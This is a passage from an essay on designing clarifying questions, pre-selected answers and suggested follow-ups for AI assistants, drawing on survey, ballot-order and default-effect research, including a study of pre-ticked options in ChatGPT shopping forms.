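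Options that are missing altogether are harder to notice. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed one group a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. The full diagram had branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. Another group saw the diagram without three of the specific causes. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", which now included the three missing causes. They attributed only 14% to that branch and the rest to the causes they could see.

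The last branch in that study directly prompted people to think about missing causes. A user reading three plausible buttons has no such prompt. They will probably notice an irrelevant button, but they are less likely to notice that none of the buttons mentions the partner's job.

### The "Other" box

The usual remedy is to add "Other" at the end of the list, with room to type. Krosnick and Presser judge this generally ineffective because people tend to keep to the listed answers. In the 2008 election poll, 8% of people volunteered an issue that wasn't on the list, when about 43% would have named one of those issues if there had been no list. In Schuman and Scott's experiment, 60% of people chose one of four listed problems that almost nobody had on their minds, even though they were invited to name another. Schwarz warns that people answering the restaurant questions are likely to leave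 out a visit to, say, a Thai restaurant, even if a final question asks about any "other" place.

An "Other" box mainly helps people who already have a definite answer and can't find it in the list. A user who knows that a partner's job is the problem will type it, but one who vaguely senses that something is missing probably won't. The box doesn't remind users of possible answers or show them what would count as one, and they have to write the answer themselves, which is the work the rest of the list saves them.

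A "no opinion" answer is another way to let people avoid the listed answers, and it works fairly well. Kalton and Schuman describe a test in which Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and 30% of people gave an opinion anyway. When the question included a "no opinion" answer, the share fell to 10% or less. "No opinion" is as easy to choose as any other answer, whereas "Other" requires the user to think of something. This suggests that "I'm not sure yet" would be more useful than "Other" in a clarifying question, at least for users who would otherwise pick an answer at random. That answer would not help the assistant learn about a concern that the list omits.

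Salganik and Levy propose a more ambitious remedy, the wiki survey, in which people choose between pairs of ideas and can add their own. Unlike an ordinary "Other" answer, an added idea becomes an option for later participants. The New York City Mayor's Office started a wiki survey with 25 ideas for a greener city. Over about four months, 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes and contributed 464 new ideas.

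An assistant's provider could similarly collect the questions that users type and turn common ones into suggestions, ideally drawing on users who had not seen a menu, since a menu may influence what people type. Pew Research Center builds some of its answer lists this way, using open questions in pilot studies. But as the second job experiment showed, even a list based on people's own answers can miss much of what they would say, especially rare concerns.

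### What open questions miss

The most obvious problem with open questions is that many people skip them. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* covers 92 open questions from more than 40 online surveys between 2018 and 2021. On average, about 18% of people left an open question blank, compared with 1–2% for a closed one. Only 3% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic declined to say whom they wanted as the party's presidential nominee, but 52% of respondents skipped a question about further measures to reduce inequality between Black and white people.

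Effort best explained the differences in non-response. Typical non-response was twice as high for questions of medium difficulty as for easy ones, and three times as high for hard ones. People also skipped more open questions on phones and tablets than on computers. Many people use assistants on a phone, and "What worries you most about this offer?" is a hard question, so a designer who replaces a list with an open question will probably lose some answers.

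People who skip an open question may differ from those who answer it. An open question favors people who are good at putting a concern into words, and a list can help the others by supplying the words. Krosnick and Presser similarly note that on knowledge tests, some people answer an open question with "don't know" even though they know, because they are unsure or can't recall the answer immediately. If users are writing in a second language or don't know the technical term for their problem, a listed answer may express what they mean better than anything they would type.

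People can also interpret an open question too narrowly. When Schuman and Presser asked about the most important problem facing the nation, far fewer people named crime in the open version than in a version that listed it, presumably because they thought of crime as a local matter and ruled it out. Listing crime made clear that it counted. KFF found a similar gap among voters. Only 3% named Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, in response to an open question, but 36% rated it extremely important when it was on a list. In the open version, 21% gave answers that KFF grouped under health care, but an answer that broad leaves it unclear what the person has in mind.

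The user with the job offer could make the same mistake as the people who left out crime. If the assistant asks "What else would you like to know?", the user may assume that it handles questions about salaries and rents, but not about a parent's health or a partner's career. A button about family would show users that they can ask about these things, even if they never click it.

Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that well-constructed closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately than open ones. But Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested the claim that open questions pick up the concerns people care about, and on balance the results supported it. Schuman and Presser thought that giving up open questions entirely would be "a serious mistake". In a passage quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, they say that researchers need open questions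 when events move fast, when new kinds of answers may appear, and when the possible answers are too many or too complex to list. The last condition usually applies to what people could ask an assistant next.

### Which findings should carry over to assistants

The survey evidence applies best to closed clarifying questions, because users answer them much as they answer survey questions, by reading a question somebody else wrote and picking an answer. The effect of number ranges should be almost the same, since it depends on users not knowing what is normal, which is often why they consult an assistant. Leaving answers off the list should matter too, perhaps more than in a survey, because it can change the advice a user gets as well as distort a statistic.

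Suggested follow-ups resemble surveys even less. The assistant hasn't asked the user anything, and the message box is the normal way to continue, whereas a survey's "Other" box is an afterthought. The 8% who gave an unlisted answer in 2008 are therefore probably a poor guide to how many users will type their own question. These experiments also don't show whether users treat buttons as a sign of what other people ask, as Tannenbaum's participants did with their menus. Some may believe that the assistant chose the buttons for them personally, which could make the buttons more or less persuasive.

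Assistants also write a new list for each conversation. Their options could fit better than a pollster's, because the assistant has read what the user wrote. But Krosnick and Presser say that a closed question of this kind is often usable only if its answers are comprehensive, and that finding those answers may take a large trial of the open version. A provider can't run that trial for each new list, so it can only test the kinds of lists its assistant tends to write.

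For a clarifying question, the choice depends mostly on whether anyone could write a complete list of answers. "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" has a limited number of answers, and users will recognize theirs. Such lists can be long. Pew Research Center offers more than 12 answers to its question about religion, and most people easily find their own. For opinions and priorities, Pew recommends four or five at most, because people struggle to keep more in mind. "What matters most to you about this offer?" has far more than five reasonable answers, so it should be an open question. Adding a few examples would make it easier to answer, but the examples would work partly as a list, since people tend to leave out whatever doesn't match them.

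An assistant can also use both forms, asking the open question first and showing options only to users who hesitate or ask for ideas. Pew Research Center's practice of putting open questions early supports this order. So does Tannenbaum's finding that the menu had less effect on participants who had made their own estimates before seeing it. The user with the job offer could mention the partner before seeing a button about salary. Users who can't think of anything would still see the buttons and be subject to all the effects described above.

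## Ordering the options

A designer who has chosen the options still has to decide which goes first. This matters because an option's place in the list can by itself change how often people choose it. Such a change is called an order effect.

One of the experiments that Krosnick and Presser review was part of the 1984 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable in a child. About two-thirds of the people saw the card in its usual order, and the rest saw it in reverse. These are the shares who put a quality among their three:

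| Quality | Places on the two cards | Higher on the card | Lower on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st and 13th | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is a good student | 1st and 13th | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| Is honest | 3rd and 11th | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 3rd and 11th | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5th and 9th | 38.6% | 40.8% |

Honesty was the most popular quality on both cards, but reversing the order moved good manners from fifth place to eleventh. The people who saw the usual order were somewhat better educated, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Interviewers then asked for the three least important qualities, and the order made almost no difference. By then people knew the card and had only ten qualities left to choose from.

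### Readers favor the top, listeners the end

Krosnick and Presser explain the effect by satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer. People reading a list usually start at the top and look for reasons to choose each option rather than reject it. If the options are plausible, they soon find such a reason. They also tire after an option or two and give the later options less thought or none. An implausible option gains little from being first, because thinking about it more only confirms that it is wrong.

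When people hear a list, the second option interrupts their thinking about the first. A pause follows the last option, which is still fresh in their memory when they answer. In the studies that Krosnick and Presser review, order effects in written lists favored early options, while nearly all of those in spoken lists favored late ones.

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analyzes 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. Interviewers read each question's two answers in one order to half the people and in the reverse order to the rest. On average, people chose an answer 2.19 percentage points more often when they heard it last. Only about a fifth of the experiments showed a statistically significant effect, but nearly all of those favored the last answer.

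The last answer gained 2.89 points among people who hadn't finished high school, 2.62 among high school graduates, and 0.57 among those with at least some college. Age made no difference. The effect was larger when the question was hard to understand, especially for people with less education, and when the answers were full sentences instead of single words.

Turning a chat menu into a spoken one without changing the order may shift the advantage from the first option to the last. Careful wording can reduce this order effect. It was 1.54 points smaller when a question sounded complete before the answers came, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?", than when it began with words like "Which of the following". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that some people start forming an answer during the short pause before the answers are read. A voice assistant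 could likewise ask "What worries you about this offer?" and pause before listing any options.

### What ballots show, and the dispute over them

Survey respondents face no consequences for careless choices, but voters can. Because some states vary the order of names, researchers can measure how a candidate's position on the ballot affects the vote. California draws the letters of the alphabet at random before each election and lists candidates in that order.

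Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, used this lottery to study more than 29,000 local elections. Candidates listed first won 33% of the vote on average, and the others won 22.9%. Most of that gap arises because candidates with few rivals are more likely to be listed first and also get a larger share of the vote wherever they are listed. After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share, enough to raise the chance of winning by about 5 points.

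A designer who pools menus of different lengths can make the same mistake. In an invented example where order has no effect, users spread their clicks evenly over a menu of two options and another of five. The first options average 35% of their menu's clicks (50% and 20%), while the other five average 26%. The 9-point gap comes entirely from pooling the two menus.

Researchers disagree about how much order matters in prominent races. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* cites a finding that George W. Bush's share of the California vote in 2000 was almost 10 points higher where his name came first than where it came last. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) examined 473 candidates in statewide California races and found no detectable effect on major-party candidates in general elections. In primaries, major-party candidates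 gained one to three points from being listed first. *How Much is Enough?* (Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen, 2005) also found little systematic evidence of an advantage in California's 1998 general election.

Ho and Imai trace part of the disagreement to how the state assigns the order. For statewide races, California holds one lottery and then rotates the names through its 80 assembly districts in a fixed sequence, so a candidate may happen to come first in districts that already favor them. If researchers also test many candidates one by one, some will, by chance, appear to gain a lot from being listed first.

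*Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, a reply from the other side, covers 402 candidates in 76 statewide California elections. More than 93% of them received more votes when listed first, according to MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*. MacInnis and colleagues also object that Ho and Imai's data contained many entry errors and that the pair's analysis didn't adjust for the party leanings of the districts. Krosnick, whose earlier findings were among those in dispute, is a co-author of the New Hampshire paper.

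In New Hampshire's 2016 presidential vote, being listed first on the ballot added 1.7 percentage points to Donald Trump's share and 1.5 to Hillary Clinton's, though only Trump's gain was statistically significant, and only barely. Larger averages in this literature call for caution because some exclude races where researchers found no effect. For example, the average of 6.86 points for New York City's 1998 Democratic primary covers only 21 of 79 races.

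The two sides agree more about where order matters. Both expect larger effects when voters know little about the candidates and have no party label to go by. *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018) makes the same prediction, though it questions whether order moved Florida's 2016 vote by even 1.2 points. In the California local elections, the effect was largest for offices such as treasurer and school board, and was not significant for mayor. Suggested follow-ups are more like the race for treasurer, since users have never seen the options and have only a few words to judge them by.

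Users can ignore a menu, but those who feel obliged to choose may be more easily swayed by the order of the options. In Ohio's 2004 presidential race, the order of candidates' names affected votes more on touch screens than on paper ballots or punch cards. MacInnis and colleagues suggest that touch screens may prompt people to vote in every race, including ones they would have left blank on paper. If so, a skip button on a clarifying question could reduce order effects as well as save time.

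### Separating position from appeal

Clicks on search results and query suggestions raise the same problem, which search researchers call position bias. An option at the top may get more clicks because of its place or because the system put its best option there. The examination model separates the two by treating a click as the product of two chances:

P(click on option *a* in place *k*) = *eₖ* × *rₐ*

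Here *eₖ* is the chance that the user looks at place *k*, whatever it contains, and *rₐ* is the option's appeal, the chance that a user who looks at it clicks. Rotation makes it possible to estimate both. The designer shows the same options to comparable users in different orders, so that each option spends time in each place. The following click rates are invented and fit the model exactly:

| Follow-up | In first place | In second place | In third place | Average |
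|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I negotiate the salary?" | 30% | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| "Compare living costs" | 20% | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| "Should I go at all?" | 35% | 28% | 21% | 28% |

If the designer had always shown the follow-ups in the table's order, users would have clicked the salary question 30% of the time, living costs 16% and "Should I go at all?" 21%, so the salary question would have looked like the favorite. With rotation, "Should I go at all?" gets more clicks in each position than the salary question does in that same position.

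Rotating the options also measures the effect of position. Users click the salary question 30% of the time when it is first and 18% when it is third, so position alone accounts for 12 percentage points. The ratio 18/30 means that users look at third place 60% as often as first. If everyone looks at first place, the salary question's appeal is 0.30 and that of "Should I go at all?" is 0.35.

The comparison needs many users, because with 100 in each group the margin of error on the 12-point difference would also be about 12 points. With 1,000 in each group, it would be about 4. Detecting an effect as small as the ones on ballots would take several thousand users in each group. The California dispute also suggests randomizing the order separately for each user. A designer who changes it by country or by week may measure differences between countries or weeks instead.

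Eye-tracking evidence suggests that people look less at items lower in a list. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA* reports a small test of a medical decision aid in which patients spent 23% of their viewing time on the first item in a list and 13% on the last. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2010), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, found that survey respondents were reluctant to pay attention to options that were hidden at first. Suggested follow-ups are therefore likely to lose more attention when users have to swipe through a row of them than when they appear in a short list.

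In the model, the chance that a user looks at an option depends only on its place. Satisficing implies that it also depends on the options above, because a user who finds a good one stops reading. In the invented table, each of the three follow-ups gets 60% as many clicks in third place as in first. If this ratio varied widely between follow-ups in real data, the model would not fit. Simple rotation can hide this problem because it moves the top option to the bottom and leaves the rest in sequence, so each option in third place always has the same two above it in the same order. Using all six orders avoids this.

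Satisficing may not fully explain order effects. Meredith and Salant (2013) found that standard models of satisficing could not fully account for the order effects in California's city council and school board elections. This is a reason to measure how often people choose the option in each position instead of assuming a steady decline from top to bottom.

### What random order can and cannot do

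Over many users, random order spreads the advantage of first place evenly among the options. But each user still sees one order and may click the first acceptable option. Krosnick and Presser point out that the resulting error is unlikely to be random across people, since some are more prone to satisfice than others. They also recommend reducing the effect itself with simple wording and short questionnaires.

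Shuffling the three original buttons about the job offer would not add the missing question of whether to go or change whose interests the options serve. When users can select several answers, some may follow a visual pattern instead of their preferences. *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* concludes that ranking by pattern can affect election results even when the order of names is fully random.

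Some lists should not be shuffled. Rent brackets or a scale from "very worried" to "not worried" would be hard to read in random order. For scales, Krosnick and Presser recommend using only two orders, forward and reverse. Meredith and Salant note that rotating ballots costs money and confuses voters. A menu that rearranged itself whenever the user scrolled back would also be confusing, so the assistant can choose a random order once and keep it for the whole conversation.

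Random order also gives up a benefit. If the assistant has good reason to think that one follow-up suits the user best, putting it first helps people who read only the top of the list. Past clicks are a poor basis for that judgment unless the designer has corrected them for position. An option listed first gets clicks because of its position, and ranking by uncorrected clicks then keeps it there.

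Putting a recommended option first is easiest to justify for technical choices, where the assistant may know more than the user. When a coding agent asks about overwriting a settings file, a "(Recommended)" label on the better option is useful advice. Putting that option first as well gives hurried users a second reason to pick it without reading further, which is risky when the action can't be undone. It also makes a high click rate weak evidence that the recommendation was good. Moving the labeled option down the list for some users would show how many of the clicks came from its position. When the question is about what the user wants, as in "What matters most to you about this offer?", the assistant has no basis for recommending an answer.

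### The order of the questions

When a form has several clarifying questions, the order of the questions matters as well as the order of the options, because an early question can change how people understand and answer a later one. One of the largest effects on record appeared when researchers asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters from other countries. Far fewer said yes when this question came first than when it followed one about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The question about American reporters had made people think about treating both sides alike.

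An early question can also lead people to leave something out of a later answer. When a question about marriage came just before one about life as a whole, some people assumed the second question was about the parts of their lives other than marriage. When questions about several parts of life came first, people tended to include their marriage in the overall judgment. Similarly, if a form has a question about salary followed by "What matters to you about this offer?", a user may not mention money because they have just discussed it, so the assistant shouldn't conclude that money is unimportant to them.

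Krosnick and Presser report that these effects occur almost entirely between questions on closely related topics, and usually between adjacent questions. The questions on a form about a job offer are all closely related. If the moving date and rent budget come first, the user may be thinking about the move by the time they reach the question about doubts. Putting "Have you decided whether to accept?" first would avoid that, and the form could skip the moving date for anyone who hasn't decided.

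In several experiments, people seemed to learn that a "yes" led to more questions, which a "no" would let them skip, and began to answer "no" to avoid them. Krosnick and Presser therefore suggest asking all the questions that can trigger follow-ups before asking any of the follow-ups. People also tend to answer later questions in a long questionnaire less carefully, so the questions whose answers would most change the assistant's reply should come early. If several orders seem equally sensible, the designer can randomize the order, as with options, and see whether the answers change.

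## Pre-selecting an answer

An option at the top of a list has an advantage, but the user still has to click it. If a form appears with an answer already ticked, that answer is the default, and it takes effect unless the user changes it. On a form about the job offer, the ticked rent budget might be "$1,500 to $2,000". A user who then presses "Continue" has given the assistant a budget, perhaps without having thought about one.

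### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, discuss three common explanations for why defaults influence choices. One is that keeping the default takes less effort. It saves a click, but when one tap changes an answer, most of the effort saved is thought. People can check whether the ticked answer is acceptable instead of comparing all the answers, which is another example of satisficing.

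People may also read the default as advice from whoever designed the choice. This depends on trust, and defaults work less well when people suspect the designer's aims differ from their own. People usually come to an assistant for advice, so they are likely to see a pre-selected answer as a recommendation, even if the model selected it arbitrarily.

The third explanation is that people feel they already have the default. They judge the other options as gains or losses relative to it, and losses weigh more heavily. In one study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, simply labeling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive. If a form for running shoes has "$100 to $150" already ticked, choosing "under $100" may feel like giving up quality.

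Jachimowicz and colleagues compared the explanations by having two trained coders rate how strongly each one applied to each of 58 sets of results on defaults. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or like the status quo, but the ease of accepting them made no clear difference. The ratings are only judgments about other people's experiments, and the status quo result was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis.

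Other evidence suggests that effort does matter. In the four experiments of *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), defaults had more influence when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. A form that users can submit with one press encourages a quick decision.

People also learn whether a default is worth following. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, had 306 people choose one of three shapes in each of 40 rounds. Each shape paid its area minus its price. The program pre-selected one shape, which participants could keep by clicking "submit", and showed the payoffs of all three after they chose. For some participants the pre-selected shape was usually the best one, and for others it rarely was.

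The researchers tested the effect in 12 rounds, scattered among the others, where the program pre-selected a shape at random. Participants whose default had been best about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance, kept it in about a third of the test rounds, so it had no effect on average. Based on the fitted line, those whose default had been best 90% of the time kept it in about 43% of the test rounds, even though it was random there. An assistant whose pre-selected answers are usually right may likewise lead users to accept the wrong ones.

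Participants could learn this because they saw what the other shapes would have paid. But someone who submits a pre-ticked budget and gets a decent pair of shoes for $140 doesn't find out that a $90 pair would have suited them just as well.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. On average, defaults changed choices by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in studies with a yes-or-no outcome. Forty-six sets of results showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Effects were larger for consumer choices, possibly because people hold those preferences less firmly.

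The 27 points are the difference between making an option the default and making its opposite the default. A designer usually needs to compare a ticked answer with no tick at all. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of people chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The two defaults were 40 points apart, but making donation the default raised the rate only 3 points above the rate with no default.

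Pre-ticking an answer can therefore have a large effect, but the effect can be small if most people would choose that answer anyway. One experiment can't show how widely this holds, but it does make 27 points a poor prediction of a pre-ticked form's effect.

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust published averages. Most of the dispute concerns nudges in general, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open and hardly change the incentives. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had a larger average effect, 0.62. About 15% of nudges were likely to backfire.

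Such averages can be too high because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, a problem known as publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied a statistical correction to the same data, and the average fell from 0.43 to 0.04. They did not report defaults separately. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was an average effect. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, this estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence somewhat favored an effect.

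Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but their source was the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exception isn't independent support. That meta-analysis's own check for missing studies suggested that the true effect might be larger than the published average, but Jachimowicz and colleagues advised caution because the results varied so much.

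Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging such different studies at all. The largest effect on food choices in the data came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. Simmons and colleagues also suggest that researchers may not bother to study defaults because everyone already knows they work, which would bias the literature in the other direction.

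The argument was still going on in September 2026. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the effects in the data were positive. The corrections assume that true effects are spread evenly around their average, so an average near zero implies many unpublished negative effects. The data would fit equally well if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. About 72% of the significant positive findings should be significant again in an exact repetition, according to a different method. This is a fair defense of the nudges that worked, but a designer doesn't know in advance whether a new form will be one of them.

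Large trials avoid much of this problem because they can include results not published in journals. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with every eligible trial run by two large US "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The published nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

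This comparison provides little evidence about defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left them out of the main analysis. Only one of the units' trials had changed a default, and institutional constraints had largely ruled out such changes. The warning about small published studies still applies.

More recent reviews also find small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations across 269 meta-analyses, or 0.06 after correction. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, after a similar correction. Both reviews cover many kinds of intervention. Defaults are probably among the stronger nudges, but none of this work gives a reliable figure for how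 much pre-ticking an option changes what people choose, compared with leaving it blank.

### The ticks in ChatGPT's shopping forms

OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a tool that asks shoppers about their budget, who the item is for and which features they care about. It can also use what ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations. The announcement doesn't mention pre-selected answers.

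*The Form Before the Answer* reports that by October 2026, pre-selected answers were standard on similar forms in ChatGPT. Mathias Ptacek, who wrote it, runs Rankscale, which sells brands tools for tracking how they appear in AI answers and so has a commercial interest in showing that the forms matter. On 20 and 21 October, Rankscale collected 7,313 ChatGPT answers to 765 buying prompts in Germany, the UK and the US. Forms came with 79.4% of the answers and had 4.4 questions on average.

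Of 24,788 multiple-choice questions, 99.4% had a pre-selected option. In 86.5% of the forms, every question had one, so a buyer could have submitted a complete form without choosing anything. This was possible in about 69% of all the AI answers. Budget was the most common topic, appearing in 87.1% of forms, and about nine in ten budget questions had the middle price band pre-selected.

Some of the ticks amount to a guess about who the buyer is:

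| Form | Ticked answer | Forms with this tick |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes, UK | Runs on "roads and pavements" | 24 of 24 |
| Running shoes, Germany | Beginner | 25 of 28 |
| Running shoes, US | Budget of $100 to $150 | 24 of 27 |
| Video games | PlayStation 5 | 80 of 85 |
| Language apps, US and UK | Spanish | 47 of 48 |

Even if each pre-selected answer suits most buyers, the full set may not. Suppose a form has four questions and each pre-selected answer is right for 80% of buyers. If the answers are unrelated, all four are right for only 41% of buyers (0.8⁴). The other 59% have to find and change at least one answer, or they get recommendations based on wrong information.

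The middle price band has a further advantage because it already looks normal, like the middle of the television-viewing scales, and the tick makes it look recommended too.

Rankscale measured how common the defaults are, but not how often buyers leave them unchanged. Ptacek says ChatGPT "steers" at the ticked middle band, but the study included no actual shoppers. The percentages also depend on which products Rankscale asked about. For example, only 7 of 86 answers about travel visas had a form.

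Profound, another company that sells such tools, ran a small study that hints at how real shoppers behave. In *The shortlist is the new shelf*, shoppers accepted the products ChatGPT named and asked nothing further in 48.9% of shopping tasks. But the instructions were to pick two products, which encouraged people to settle, and the study didn't examine pre-selected answers.

### Measuring what a tick does

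OpenAI, or anyone else who runs such a form, could measure the effect directly by randomizing which answer is ticked. Users would see the same questions and options in the same order, and only the tick would differ. One group has to see the question with nothing ticked. The percentages in this example are invented:

| Ticked answer | Submit "under $100" | Submit "$100 to $150" | Submit "over $150" |
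|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Under $100 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| $100 to $150 | 17% | 70% | 13% |
| Over $150 | 24% | 28% | 48% |

When the middle band is already ticked, 70% of people submit it, compared with 40% when nothing is ticked, so the tick adds 30 percentage points. If the tick puts nobody off the middle band, then out of every 100 people, 40 would have chosen it anyway and 30 choose it because of the tick. Those 30 are half of the 60 who would otherwise have chosen a different band.

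Without the first row, the designer could only compare one tick with another. Moving the tick from "under $100" to the middle band raises the middle band's share from 27% to 70%. This 43-point difference combines the 30 points the middle band gains from its own tick with the 13 points it loses when the tick is on a cheaper band. The 27-point average for defaults comes from this kind of comparison.

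Some people will skip a blank question or abandon the form. The designer should include them by calculating every percentage from all the users who saw the form. People who fill in a blank form may have firmer budgets than people who submit a pre-filled one, so a designer who compares only submitted forms could mistake a difference between people for an effect of the pre-selected answer.

A test with 100 people in each group would clearly show an effect of 30 points, but it would take about 2,700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 3 points in the donation experiment. A small test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the tick is harmless.

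The experiment shows how much the pre-selected answer changes the budgets people submit, but not which budgets are closer to what they want. Someone who chose "under $100" on the blank form may have been guessing too. The designer could ask another random group to type a budget before seeing any price bands. If about 40% of that group typed an amount between $100 and $150, the blank form would be the better record of what buyers had in mind. The designer could also check how often people in each group later change their budget or reject the recommendations as too expensive.

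### When to tick an answer and when to leave it blank

A default is most useful when it records something the user has already said. If a user asks for shoes for running to work through the city, ticking "roads and pavements" in advance saves a tap and, like the opening line about Windows 10, shows the user an assumption they can easily correct.

Pre-selecting a guess about a fact can also be acceptable if the user is sure to know the right answer. People know which games console they own, so someone without a PlayStation 5 can correct a form that has it ticked, if they look at it. But the tick saves time only if it is right for most users. If the assistant has no idea which console someone owns, that person can answer a blank question correctly in less time than it takes to notice a wrong tick.

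A pre-selected budget is harder to justify. Nothing in a request for "good running shoes" suggests $100 to $150, and a buyer with no amount in mind can't tell that the selected range is wrong. An assistant could leave the question blank and offer "no fixed budget" as an answer. It could also skip the question and recommend shoes at several prices, so that buyers see what more money gets them before setting a budget.

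Pre-ticking can also make the model's guess look like the user's request. ChatGPT turns the submitted answers into a new prompt, including any budget the model guessed. The assistant may then leave out an $89 pair that the buyer would have liked. To prevent this, it needs to track which answers the user actually chose and treat the rest as assumptions. Its reply could begin, "I assumed a budget of $100 to $150, but there is also a good pair for $89."

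Some questions should never have a pre-selected answer. Pre-selecting "Career growth" under "What matters most to you about this offer?" suggests a preference to someone who may still be working out their own. Pre-selecting "Yes" under "Have you decided whether to accept?" would be worse, because a user in a hurry could miss the question and receive a plan for moving before deciding whether to take the job.

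The same applies where a wrong answer could hurt someone. Almost all the pain-relief forms in Rankscale's data ask who the medicine is for. If "adult" is pre-ticked and the user doesn't notice, the advice could be unsafe for a child, so the user should have to answer that question. Consent is another example, and some laws already restrict pre-ticked boxes for it.

If a form needs both kinds of question, the designer can tick the answers that come from the user's message and leave the others blank, so the questions that need some thought stand out. A short label such as "from your message" would show users where a tick came from, so they don't mistake it for a recommendation.

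## Suggesting what to ask next

When an assistant suggests follow-ups, it has to guess what the user might want to know next, and the user may have nothing to compare the suggestions with. With a clarifying question, the user can often recognize a wrong answer, even a pre-selected one, because the question is about a request they have already made.

### How an assistant writes follow-ups

After a reply, a language model commonly reads the latest exchange and writes a few questions the user is likely to ask. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which helps people plan a family's afternoon. The user picks goals, such as shopping or taking the children to a match, and the program works out which can be met together. Whenever the plan changes, GPT-4.1-mini receives the goals the plan meets, the goals it misses and the user's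 earlier questions. It is instructed, with examples, to propose natural questions that could help. The one to three questions it writes appear as buttons above the message box.

This method favors questions that continue in the same direction. Because the model works from the conversation so far, it tends to reuse its words and keep its assumptions. If a reply covers the salary, living costs and the move, the model has plenty of text about taking the job and none about a partner's career. *Bridging Information Gaps with Comprehensive Answers* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier models for writing follow-up questions often repeated themselves or stayed too close to the preceding text.

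Asking for likely questions adds to the problem. Suppose 100 people read the reply about the job offer, and 30 would next ask about the salary, 25 about living costs, 20 about the move, 10 about whether to go at all, 8 about their partner's work and 7 about something else. The three likeliest questions cover 75 people, and all three suit someone who is going to accept.

But those 75 people would have asked their questions anyway, so the buttons only save them some typing. A button about the partner's work would save typing for just 8 people, but it might remind another 20 of something they would have missed. Ranking questions by how likely people are to ask them does not count those 20.

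The effect can build up over a conversation, because each click becomes part of what the model reads next. After "How do I negotiate the salary?", the new buttons might offer a counteroffer email and typical signing bonuses. If nine in ten suggestions stay on the current subject and the user clicks one at random each time, there is a 59% chance that the first five clicks all stay on it. If six in ten do, the chance is 8%. Staying on the subject is often right. Someone fixing an error in a program, for example, wants the next step and would find a change of subject annoying.

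Fouilhé and colleagues saw a possible sign of this pull in their own system. They gave 66 people 15 minutes to find the best plan for an afternoon with 19 competing goals. The participants asked 1,679 questions, 61.7% of them through the buttons. They asked whether the plan could include another goal far more often than they asked any other type of question. The researchers suggest this was because the model kept offering that type of question and people kept clicking it.

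Their experiment can't show what people would have asked without the buttons, because the other 65 participants chose from a fixed set of question types and couldn't type freely. In an earlier pilot, lay users struggled to come up with questions and asked only a narrow range, which is one reason the researchers wanted suggestions. The buttons may therefore have replaced one narrow range with another. This didn't visibly hurt results, since the two groups scored almost the same, 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27.

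### Asking about what the reply left out

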